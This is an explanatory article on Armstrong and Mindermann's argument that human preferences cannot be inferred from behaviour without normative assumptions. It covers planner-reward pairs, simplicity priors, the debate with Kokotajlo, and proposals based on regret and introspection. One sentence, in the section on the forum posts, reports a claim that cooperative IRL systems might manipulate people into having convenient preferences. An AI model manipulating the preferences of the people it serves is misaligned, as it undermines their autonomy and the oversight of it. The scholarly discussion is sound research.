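# Stuart Armstrong's argument that learning human preferences requires normative assumptions

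## Inferring what people want from what they do

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, has argued that observation alone cannot reveal human preferences. He says that even predicting everything a person will do would not be enough to determine what that person wants. A perfect record of someone's behaviour fits many incompatible accounts of what they wanted, and choosing the simplest account does not reliably identify the right one. The machine's designers have to add assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. He and Sören Mindermann proved a version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), and a year later Armstrong published a research agenda in which he tried to supply the missing assumptions.

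### Learning a reward instead of copying behaviour

A *policy*, written π, specifies what an agent does in every possible situation, like a lookup table with an action listed for each one. A person's policy covers everything they would do, not just what they plan to do, so it includes slips of the tongue, bad bets, and whatever they would do when drunk or under threat. A *reward function*, written R, scores actions in situations, and researchers use it to represent what an agent wants.

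In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and the computer searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), as Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe it, instead infers an agent's preferences and beliefs from its actions. They note that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values.

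Inferring a person's reward function is useful even if their policy already tells you what they do. Andrew Ng and Russell, who set out the IRL problem in 2000, argued that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. A compact description also transfers better to new situations. A table of one driver's reactions on the streets of one town doesn't cover another town, but "get there soon, hit nothing, don't brake hard" applies in both. Engineers have used rewards inferred from expert drivers to guide self-driving vehicles through environments that the experts never drove in.

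The other reason is that people want machines to do better than people. The researcher Paul Christiano points out that making a model of human behaviour more accurate only brings it closer to mimicry. To go further, a machine needs some account of which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. A machine can in principle outperform the person it learns from. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites a 2007 result by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, whose method can find a policy that does so.

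All of this assumes that a reward function can fairly represent what someone wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that because some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that no single scale can rank them. Armstrong's argument does not depend on settling this dispute. He accepts reward functions for the sake of argument and asks whether a learner could identify the right one from behaviour.

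### Noise and bias

To infer a person's wants from their actions, a learner must assume something about how the wants produce the actions. The oldest and crudest assumption is that the person acts optimally. Ng and Russell's original method looked for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour scored higher than every alternative by a margin.

Since nobody behaves optimally all the time, most later work assumes *noisy rationality*. The person usually picks the better option, sometimes slips, and slips less often when more is at stake. In symbols, the probability of taking action a in situation s is

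$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s,a)\big)$$

where Q_R(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action, and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choices are random. As β grows they approach perfection. Much current work still turns this one dial. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), researchers have let β vary with the kind of feedback people give, with their expertise and from one person to the next, while others have built known human heuristics into the model and often got better results.

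Random errors in people's choices average out over many observations, but biases don't. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's judgements towards it. In experiments by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. If high digits added five dollars to people's bids for a box of chocolates, averaging a thousand of those bids would give a precise estimate of a price that was five dollars too high. A learner that assumed people were rational apart from random noise would conclude, with growing confidence, that people whose numbers end in high digits like chocolate more than others do.

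One could add terms to the model for anchoring, overconfidence and other biases, one at a time. Christiano doubts that this gets easier with each addition. Human decisions, he writes, come from a mess of interacting processes shaped by evolutionary pressures, and a model of how people depart from rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour.

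### The planner, a second unknown

In Armstrong's framework, a *planner*, written p, turns a reward function R, which represents what an agent wants, into a policy π, which describes how it acts. This is written p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed behaviour form a *planner-reward pair*, or a decomposition of the policy.

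The learner observes the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward R, but a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Jessica Taylor gave an example in a comment on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). Humans might like apples, or they might not like them but have some irrationality that makes them act as though they did. The behaviour is the same either way, so no amount of data about apple-eating can distinguish the two. Anchoring raises the same problem. It is usually considered a bias, but a learner could equally treat it as part of the reward, as a preference for paying prices that resemble one's social security number.

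Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) already knew that behaviour underdetermines reward, but the ambiguities they knew about are milder than the one Armstrong describes. For example, doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change how an optimal agent behaves, so the learner cannot recover the scale. It doesn't need to, because the same actions are optimal either way.

Shaping produces a subtler family of equivalent rewards. It uses any function Φ that assigns a number to each state of the world. The agent gains Φ on arriving in a state (discounted at the usual rate for future rewards) and loses Φ on leaving. These gains and losses cancel along any route, apart from a fixed amount set by the starting point, so the best policy stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that, for a noisily optimal expert in an environment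 with fixed rules, behaviour determines the reward only up to changes of this kind, however rich the data.

Two rewards that agree under one set of rules can disagree under another, which matters once the learner leaves the environment. Here, though, more observation helps. Someone who has only been observed in a kitchen stocked with tea has revealed nothing about whether they prefer tea to coffee, but observing them in a kitchen with both can reveal it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if the environments' rules are different enough from one another (technically, linearly independent), what the learner has inferred will transfer to new environments, even where the reward itself is not fully determined.

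Armstrong and Mindermann state explicitly that observing a person in more environments will not resolve the trade-off between planner and reward. The policy π already specifies what the person would do in every environment, and every compatible planner-reward pair reproduces all of that behavior.

Christiano had posed much the same challenge, which he called the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what a human wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of that human's behaviour. He considered the problem wide open even with every practical obstacle removed.

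### An agent with three buttons

In the forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong illustrates his argument with an agent whose entire algorithm fits in a few lines. The agent, H, can press two buttons, B₀ and B₁, and an outside observer can press a third, X. H starts by pressing B₀ every turn and switches to the other button whenever the observer presses X. After a large number of turns, H shuts off.

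Armstrong offers three reward functions that might describe what H wants. Suppose H runs for ten turns and the observer presses X once, after the sixth turn, so that H presses B₀ six times and B₁ four times.

| Reward function | What earns a point | What X does to H | Points in the ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₀ | Pressing B₀ | Coerces it, like forced brain surgery | 6 |
| R₁ | Pressing B₁ | Frees it, as from tiresome social obligations | 4 |
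| R₂ | Pressing B₀ while the count of X presses is even, B₁ while it is odd | Changes which button gives it pleasure | 10 |

Each reward function is paired with a planner that reproduces H's behaviour. With R₀, H is rational until someone tampers with it; with R₁, H is rational but someone had been holding it back; and with R₂, H is rational throughout. The three pairs predict the same button presses for every possible sequence of X, but they have opposite implications for how to help H. Someone who wants to help should keep people away from X if R₀ is right, but press X once and then guard it if R₁ is right.

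The reader has H's full algorithm, and the words "coerces" and "frees" appear nowhere in it. There is nothing more to inspect, whereas in Taylor's apple case one might hope to settle the question by looking inside the person's head.

Readers objected that H is too simple to support the argument. One, in the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, compared it to a retractable pen, whose tip withdraws when someone presses the button but which nobody thinks has preferences. Another thought that even a thermostat has more claim to goals than H, and suggested chess programs as a better test. Armstrong replied that H was an example, not a proof, and that many human values, the ones people haven't examined much, behave rather like H and its buttons. He argued that chess programs raise the same problem, since one that holds on to its bishops could be aiming to keep them, or aiming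 to win with a badly programmed estimate of their value.

The pen objection has some force. H contains nothing that represents a goal, so it is unsurprising that nobody can find one in it. In the same thread, Armstrong accepted that a reward function applies more naturally to an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the one that scores best, and he said his own solution would use that idea. People do some of this, but they are also physical creatures with many equivalents of the X button, including drugs, propaganda and surgery. Anyone deciding which of these override a person's preferences and which only change them faces the same three-way choice.

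Another reader proposed that X has damaged the agent if pressing it lowers the agent's evolutionary fitness. This test would select a reward function, but only by using a doubtful standard from outside the behaviour. Christiano had remarked that "reproductive success" is the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, but that it isn't the answer anyone is looking for.

### Occam's razor as a way out

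Many hypotheses often fit the same data. Infinitely many rules continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, and most of them give a bizarre fifth term, but people expect 10 because adding 2 each time is a simple rule. Learning from finite evidence depends on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, so it is natural to hope that the razor will also rule out the bizarre planner-reward pairs.

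To measure simplicity exactly, Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because a program that prints it has to contain roughly the whole record. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A learner can then apply Occam's razor by giving hypotheses with shorter programs more weight in its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence.

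Looking for the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour does not single out the *intended pair*, the one that people would accept as a reasonable account of that person's wants and mistakes. The 2018 theorem shows that the *degenerate pairs*, which reproduce the policy trivially and give no useful information about wants, have programs about as short as those of any pair that fits. The intended pair might seem simpler, since "she wants to be healthy and is bad at resisting cake" sounds simpler than "she wants precisely the sequence of actions she performed", and Armstrong writes that he at first thought complexity might help. When the AI Alignment Forum reposted his piece in a series on value learning, Rohin Shah added a note for machine-learning readers. He thought the argument suggested, without proving, that regularisation, the practice of penalising a model for being complicated,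 would fail here as well.

### From forum posts to a research agenda

Armstrong's idea grew from a forum complaint into a research programme in about three years. On 15 September 2016 he posted his criticism of IRL and of *cooperative* IRL, a variant in which a human who knows the reward function works alongside a machine that doesn't. He wrote that both used underspecified models of humans, and that a learner might settle on something like "the hypothalamus is the human" and treat the rest of the brain as complicated noise. Christiano and Taylor disputed the post's separate claim that such systems would manipulate people into having convenient preferences. There was less to dispute about underspecification, because Christiano had already written about it. Armstrong replied, with some annoyance at himself, that knowing about Christiano's earlier post would have saved him from rediscovering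 the same ideas.

The three-button post followed on 13 October 2017 and already included a short version of the complexity theorem. Armstrong then wrote several follow-ups about bias and noise, the feeling of regret as evidence, and Kolmogorov complexity, and summarized them on 28 November. The paper with Mindermann appeared as a preprint that December, titled *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Mindermann had been an intern, still used that title when it announced that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had accepted the paper for 2018. The conference proceedings use the later title, which mentions Occam's razor.

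In 2019 Armstrong turned to developing a solution. He published "Research Agenda v0.9" on 17 June and wrote many short posts for it to link to, including *Combining individual preference utility functions*.

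## The 2018 result: what is proved and what is disputed

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, assume that the learner is given the person's whole policy π. They call a planner-reward pair (p, R) *compatible* with π if p(R) = π. For simplicity, they also assume finitely many situations and actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a person who always does the same thing in the same situation, though the results don't depend on that last assumption.

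To illustrate the argument, suppose Nora abstains from alcohol at home and drinks at parties. Some of her friends think she wants to stay sober but gives in to social pressure. Others think she enjoys drinking in company and sees no point in drinking alone. Both explanations predict the same behavior.

### Any reward function fits

Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores R and always outputs π. With this planner, Nora abstains at home and drinks at parties whether she wants to be drunk all the time, wants never to be drunk, or wants nothing at all.

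Nobody would propose that planner as a serious model of a person, but rejecting it requires an assumption about planners that Nora's behaviour doesn't supply. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite the 2018 paper as having settled that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences. Theorem 1 is enough to support that claim.

How much harm could a machine do by acting on the wrong reward function? Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by the *loss* (they call it regret), the reward a policy forgoes compared with the best policy. Write V for the total reward a policy can expect to collect, V* for the most that any policy could collect, and π_m for the machine's own policy. Then

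$$\text{Loss}(\pi_m, R) = V^*_R - V^{\pi_m}_R, \qquad \max_R \text{Loss}(\pi_m, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi', R}\text{Loss}(\pi', R).$$

Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst loss possible. For any reward function R, the machine's reward under −R is the negative of its reward under R, so its losses under the two add up to V*_R + V*_{−R}. At least one of those losses must be half of that total or more. For the R that makes the total largest, the total is the worst loss possible, because the worst thing anyone can do to a person who wants R is to pursue −R perfectly.

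Suppose a machine decides whether to hand Nora a drink at one party. If she wants it, getting it is worth 1 to her and going without is worth −1. If she doesn't, these values are reversed. Handing it over loses nothing if she wants it and 2 points if she doesn't. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average in either case, which is half the maximum loss, and no other choice has a better worst case. Knowing her policy doesn't help, since by Theorem 1 both reward functions are compatible with it.

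This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't show how likely the bad case is. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved it in 2017 for an agent that sees a corrupted version of its reward. One NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper observed that the planner takes the place of the corruption, and doubted that the transfer had taken much work. The reviewer advised them to emphasize their result about simplicity, which the reviewer considered the novel and important part. Another reviewer was less impressed overall, objecting that the paper contained no experiments with people and that existing IRL methods perform well enough without any guarantee of finding the true reward.

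A result from July 2026 has the same shape as Theorem 1 but concerns the comparisons that companies use to train language models, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j as

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)$$

where v is how good each answer really is, β is how much attention the person pays, and η is any default tendency, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. Choose any values of v and β at all. Setting η to whatever is left over then reproduces the data perfectly, and Xing concludes that neither a prior over rewards nor more comparisons of the same kind can fix this.

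Xing suggests recording how long people take to choose. In an older experiment that Xing reanalyses, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while each response time carried 0.035 bits. Response times are useful in practice, but they do not get around Theorem 1, because they are behaviour too and a complete policy already includes them. A learner can infer a close call from a slow response only if it assumes that people hesitate over close calls. The experimenter could check that assumption for the tilted bars because they had set the angles, but nobody has set Nora's preferences, so it cannot be checked that way for her.

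### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann's case against using simplicity to choose between compatible pairs rests on three degenerate ones. Two of them use a reward function built from the policy itself:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For Nora, R_π gives a point for abstaining at home and a point for drinking at a party.

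| Planner | Reward function | Scores at home | Scores at a party | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | abstain 0, drink 0 | abstain 0, drink 0 | Ignores the scores and follows π |
| Greedy | R_π | abstain 1, drink 0 | abstain 0, drink 1 | Takes the highest score |
| Anti-greedy | −R_π | abstain −1, drink 0 | abstain 0, drink −1 | Takes the lowest score |

In every row, Nora abstains at home and drinks at parties, but a machine would treat her very differently depending on which of the three reward functions it tried to satisfy. With the zero reward, nothing that happens to her would matter. With R_π, the machine would help her keep doing exactly what she does now, including her mistakes. With −R_π, it would try to get her to drink at home and stay sober at parties.

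The anti-greedy pair is a case of a general trick. Any planner p has a negative, −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat that function's negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel, so (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R). Nora's friends think she wants to be sober and gives in at parties. Negating both the planner and the reward in their explanation gives one in which she wants to be drunk, perversely denies herself at home, and gets what she wants only when other people are around.

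Fixing the planner in advance removes the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs, but a reward function closely related to R_π still fits the behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that for a noisily rational agent, the reward function log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability of each action, always fits the observed behaviour perfectly. If Nora drank at 90 per cent of parties, drinking would score log 0.9 and abstaining log 0.1, and a noisily rational agent with those scores would drink at 90 per cent of parties.

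### What the pairs cost in bits

Proposition 7 of Armstrong and Mindermann puts the Kolmogorov complexity of the degenerate pairs, written K, close to the minimum. Start from the shortest program that outputs the policy, which is K(π) bits long. To turn it into the greedy pair, add an instruction to score 1 for whatever action that program outputs and 0 for the rest, and another to take the highest score. The indifferent pair needs even less. The length of these additions is the same whether the policy is Nora's two-entry table or everything a real person would ever do. A programming language counts as *reasonable*, with constant c, if each such conversion costs at most c bits, so

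$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\pi) + c.$$

Conversely, running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, and this is another short instruction. No compatible pair, including the intended one, can therefore be more than c bits shorter than the policy. This means the degenerate pairs are within 2c bits of the shortest compatible pair.

Proposition 8 deals with the negated pairs. Inserting two minus signs adds at most c bits to a pair's complexity, and inserting them again restores the original pair, so the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits. Suppose a learner gives each pair a prior weight of 2^(−K), so that every extra bit halves the weight, and suppose c = 10. The odds between a pair and its negative then lie between 1024 to 1 for and 1024 to 1 against, because 2¹⁰ = 1024. Observing Nora cannot change these odds, because both pairs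 give the same probability to anything she might do.

In ordinary inference, a little evidence can overcome odds of 1024 to 1. Someone who starts out that confident that a coin is fair rather than two-headed will be at even odds after seeing ten heads in a row. Nora's friends have no comparable evidence to gather.

Whether the factor of 1024 favours the intended pair depends on the language. The intended pair might seem shorter because it has no minus signs, but if the built-in routine looks for the lowest number, as it would in a language designed for minimising costs, the anti-greedy planner is the one without a minus sign. Someone could also design a language in which the intended pair has a one-letter name, but they would have to know the intended pair first. The reviewer who liked the simplicity result had a related worry about c. This one constant has to cover all the conversions at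 once, and if it turned out to be large, the bounds would mean very little.

Program length may be the wrong measure of complexity, because it leaves out running time. R_π seems wasteful to compute with, since the greedy planner has to run the whole policy once for every available action to find the one that scores 1. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that add running time, or its logarithm, to program length. The indifferent pair is unaffected, because it runs the policy once and never evaluates the reward function. To keep the greedy and anti-greedy pairs low in complexity, they need the extra assumption that planners can read the reward function's source code. The planner can then recognise the form of R_π and run the policy inside it directly.

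They also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. All three degenerate pairs fail that test, but hybrids of them pass. For example, a hybrid could describe Nora as indifferent at home, where she follows her policy for no reason, and greedy at parties, where she gets a point for following it.

Because of hybrids like this, ruling out known bad reward functions achieves little. In the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a reader described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich, and argued that this episode was enough to discard any reward function on which the reader would rather have been stabbed. Armstrong agreed that rejecting a specific reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information. But he said that many other wrong ones are simpler than the right one, and that anyone who supplied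 enough information to exclude them all would have specified the right one by hand. The reader replied that a few tests might remove most of the dangerous candidates, if not all of them, but neither had a way to count how many would remain.

### The conjecture

Propositions 7 and 8 show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair, but they don't rule out that the intended pair is simpler than the degenerate ones, or even the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann think the intended pair is markedly more complex than the simplest one. They state this as Conjecture 9, and nobody has proved it.

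An earlier draft presented it as a theorem, with the difficult part as an assumption. The draft defined a function that measures how far each action falls short of the best-scoring action available at that moment:

$$B(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) - \max_a R(s,a)$$

For the indifferent and greedy pairs, B is 0 everywhere, and for the anti-greedy pair it is −1 everywhere. If Nora gets a point for abstaining wherever she is, B is 0 at home and −1 at parties. The theorem assumed that, for the intended pair, describing B along with the policy takes over 5c bits more than describing the policy alone. The reviewer called this a strong assumption without a justification and suspected that the 5 was chosen to make the proof work. After reading the reply to the reviews, the same reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, though the assumption remains unproved.

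Three informal arguments support the conjecture. First, for a real person, B would be an extremely detailed record of when they fail to get what they want and by how much, and the degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Second, human judgement decides what counts as the intended pair, and because that judgement is the product of a particular history, there is no obvious reason for it to favour short programs. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates people's wants from their errors, and they haven't found one.

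### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the point about degenerate pairs but disputed the conjecture. He wrote that Proposition 7 would still be true if the intended pair happened to be the shortest way to generate the policy. The greedy pair contains a program for what Nora does. If the shortest such program works by having her want sobriety and give in to her friends, then the greedy pair consists of the intended pair plus some extra code. A learner that looked for the shortest pair would then find the intended one first.

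On this view, the supporting arguments don't show that the intended pair is longer than the alternatives. A human being comes from a vast, messy neural network, so any program that generates one will be complex, and the intended pair can be both very complex and the shortest available. The intended pair contains more information than the policy, but so does every way of generating a policy. Physicists, like philosophers and economists, have searched for a long time without finishing, and few people conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

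Kokotajlo's more ambitious objection, also based on physics, was that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws. That split has degenerate versions too. In one, the universe begins as an empty void and the only law is that everything that happens, happens. In another, the initial conditions are the entire history and the laws do nothing. Both are almost as short as the shortest real theory, but they give terrible answers to hypothetical questions. For example, they imply that if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet, history would have gone exactly as it did.

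Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict what happens, including what would happen in other circumstances. For a human, the equivalent is finding the policy, which the learner here already has. Physicists could finish their job with unlimited data and computing power, but someone looking for preferences would still have a decision to make. He makes the same distinction in *preferences as an instinctive stance*, where he says we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict people better. Kokotajlo answered that physicists would want laws even if they knew every event in history, because they need laws to answer hypothetical questions.

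Armstrong's argument is the stronger one here. A complete policy covers every situation Nora could be in, including those that never happen, while a complete history of the universe covers only what did happen. A physicist who had the equivalent of a policy could look up what would follow from posting the launch codes, so the choice between rival sets of laws would hardly matter. But even when we know everything Nora would do, it still matters a great deal which of her friends is right.

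Armstrong defended the conjecture by arguing again that the intended pair has to encode information about bias, such as that anchoring is a bias and paying more for better chocolate isn't. He compared the pairs to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, complicated one, the second file must be larger unless there is a simple way to get the second picture from the first. Kokotajlo said that this begged the question, because if the intended pair really is the shortest program for the policy, getting the second picture from the first takes no extra information. Armstrong allowed that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, but took the fact that nobody had found one as evidence against it.

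If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, there is a one-sentence recipe: search for the shortest program that generates the person's behaviour, and read off its two parts, a planner and a reward function. Nobody could carry out that search for a human being, so the failure to find the biases this way is fairly weak evidence about whether they are there to be found. Kokotajlo has therefore shown that the case for Conjecture 9 is incomplete, but he hasn't shown that the conjecture is false and doesn't believe that he has. He suspects that the shortest program for a human being would have many components and no clean division into planner and reward function, which would leave people arguing about which components a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

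Proposition 8 holds whether or not Conjecture 9 is true. Even if the intended pair is the shortest, its exact opposite is at most c bits longer. A learner that chose only the shortest program would then get Nora's preferences right, but a different programming language could reverse the ranking. If c = 10, a learner that weighted programs by simplicity would give the opposite of what she wants at least about a thousandth of the weight it gives the truth, however long it watched her. If Conjecture 9 is true, the learner would do much worse, because the odds against the intended pair double with each bit by which it is longer than a degenerate one.

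## Normative assumptions: what they are and where they could come from

Nora's friends can't settle their disagreement by watching her, so they need something other than her behaviour to decide it. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong defines a *normative assumption* as one that favours a planner-reward pair (p, R) over another pair (p′, R′) even though both produce the same policy. One example is the assumption that someone who regrets a drink the next morning didn't really want it. If Nora regrets what she drinks at parties, this assumption favours the friends who think she wants to stay sober.

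A learner can build such an assumption into its prior by giving less weight to pairs in which people regret getting what they wanted. Or it can wait until it sees Nora's regret and then shift weight from one pair to the other, although both pairs predicted that regret equally well. Armstrong considers the two methods equivalent but notes that one is sometimes feasible to compute when the other isn't.

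Armstrong concludes that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, and don't merely help a learner discover it. Most assumptions help people find out about something that exists anyway. If a surveyor assumes that the ground is level, for example, a later measurement can prove the assumption wrong. Nothing Nora does could disprove the assumption about regret, because every compatible pair already predicts everything she does. People can still criticise a normative assumption, but only by asking whether the reward function it leads to is a good account of what someone wants.

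Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that are only about what is. Here the behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". They also put the point in terms of probability:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

If Nora wants to be sober, the probability of her behaviour depends on the prior probability of each planner, P(p), which someone has to supply.

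One reader objected that Armstrong was assuming moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think. Armstrong has since said that this makes little difference, because realists and anti-realists would build the same assumptions into the machine. An anti-realist chooses to accept them because they agree with our intuitions, while a realist thinks they are true and cites the same intuitions.

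### Taking regret at face value

Armstrong's first candidate is that people's feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about what they want. In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. This person says "I'm happy with my gift" after getting the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" after getting the iPhone.

The reward function has four weights. Getting the sword instead of the iPhone is worth α. Saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" is worth β, plus an extra γ if the gift was the sword or δ if it was the iPhone. Armstrong considers only a fully rational planner and a fully anti-rational one. What the person says then implies

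$$\text{rational: } \beta+\gamma \ge 0 \ge \beta+\delta \qquad\quad \text{anti-rational: } \beta+\gamma \le 0 \le \beta+\delta$$

Neither condition involves α, so the person might prefer either gift. They might say "happy" when they have the sword simply because they enjoy saying it then. The assumption about regret requires α to be at least 0, so the person can't prefer the iPhone. But it doesn't rule out the anti-rational planner, under which the person wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but is very bad at lying.

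Letting the person act helps test the failed-liar interpretation. Suppose they can raise or lower their chance of getting the sword, and they try to get it. The assumption fixes which gift they want, so a planner that is anti-rational about everything no longer fits, because it would make them avoid the sword. The failed-liar interpretation now requires a planner that is rational about getting swords and anti-rational about talking. Switching between the two takes extra code, so a preference for short programs counts against this planner, especially if the pattern holds in many variants of the experiment. Simplicity could not choose between a pair and its negative before, but it can help here because the assumption fixes the sign of the reward, which prevents flipping the planner and the reward together.

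Expressions of regret depend on context. Someone who unwraps an iPhone in front of the relative who gave it to them may say they are happy out of politeness. If the assumption needs a complicated list of when it applies, its simplicity no longer helps much, and the learner must again distinguish complex biases from real wants. Armstrong suggests asking people whether the regret they expressed was genuine, and assuming that their answers are right. He also warns that regret needs balancing with other assumptions, or the result would be a machine that only minimises regret. A reader pointed out that some people might regret every choice they make, in which case their regret would reveal nothing.

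In a follow-up post, Armstrong considered trusting people's answers about their values more generally. People lie and mislead themselves, and a database of statements labelled as true or false doesn't solve this, because other people have to supply the labels. He then turned to emotions and to narratives, the stories that people tell about themselves. He imagined three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, hearing a random number changes what people will pay. In the second, being insulted or complimented by the seller changes it, and in the third, the insult or compliment comes with the whole world watching. Armstrong would call the first response a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the second somewhere in between. He thinks people draw these distinctions, which don't follow from logic alone, by judging what is relevant, and that in their stories about themselves,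 pride and shame are relevant but random numbers aren't. He proposed training a machine to recognise the important emotions and narratives before letting it learn from people's answers, though he admitted that the distinctions would vary between cultures.

### Looking inside the head

How someone reaches a decision might reveal more about their preferences than the decision alone. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think his confidence means he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win.

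They write a short program for each version of Alice. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, but the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

This works only if the variables represent what their names indicate. If the number that the second program computes is really Bob's chance of winning, the same code describes an Alice who wants money and thinks Bob is bluffing. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as symbol grounding, the old problem of what connects a symbol inside a system to a thing outside it. The problem also arises for brains, which don't even have named variables.

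One could also watch what Alice does in other situations, such as when Bob flirts with her or after she glimpses his cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that this would satisfy any normal observer, but only because normal observers already assume a lot about people. An agent could want Bob and still act, in every situation, exactly like someone who wants money, though no one would recognise that agent as human.

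After Armstrong published *Learning human preferences* (2020), the commenter Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. Armstrong answered in his next post by distinguishing three kinds of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of the agent's policy. *White-box* knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm inside, including which parts send information to which. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels to those parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". A perfect brain model would give white-box knowledge without the labels.

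Armstrong thinks simplicity is very effective at choosing among the many algorithms that produce the same policy, but that it can't choose the labels for an algorithm's parts. If the labels have to fit a diagram in which beliefs and preferences both feed into an action selector, swapping "beliefs" and "preferences" still fits. So does applying those two labels to wires that just pass signals along, and calling the rest of the brain the "action selector". This second labelling is nearly the same as the indifferent pair, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because it doesn't have to specify where one part ends and another begins. Armstrong would add more information about what the words mean, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that shouting and a red face indicate anger.

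A reader replied that separating preferences from the rest can make a description shorter. In a hockey match, for instance, separating them makes it much easier to describe what happens when the teams switch sides. Armstrong answered that people find this separation easy because they already have a theory of mind, an understanding of others as having beliefs and wants. He allowed that a machine without a theory of mind might find it easy too, and thought researchers should investigate this empirically.

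### Why reading other people feels easy

People often work out what others want. A friend might guess that Nora would rather stay sober, hear her confirm it, and correctly predict that she'll accept a lift home early. The friend seems to have inferred her preferences from behaviour alone, which Armstrong argues is impossible.

Armstrong's explanation is that people share normative assumptions without noticing them. He suggests that evolution has equipped them with *empathy modules*, which estimate what someone wants, and prediction modules, which use that estimate to predict what the person will do. Write E for an empathy module, h for Nora's behaviour in ordinary circumstances, and ȟ for her own inner record of her deliberations. Then for two friends, 1 and 2,

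$$E_{1}(h) \approx E_{2}(h) \approx E_{\text{Nora}}(\check{h}).$$

Her friends reach similar verdicts, and so does she. They agree because their modules are similar, and the predictions succeed because the two kinds of module evolved together. (In Nora's case the friends disagree, which can happen because the modules are only roughly alike.)

The verdicts also feel simple because the human brain already contains the complicated part. Armstrong compares them to explaining lightning by saying that Thor is angry. That feels simpler to humans than electromagnetism, but a program for it would be far longer because it would have to include Thor's mind.

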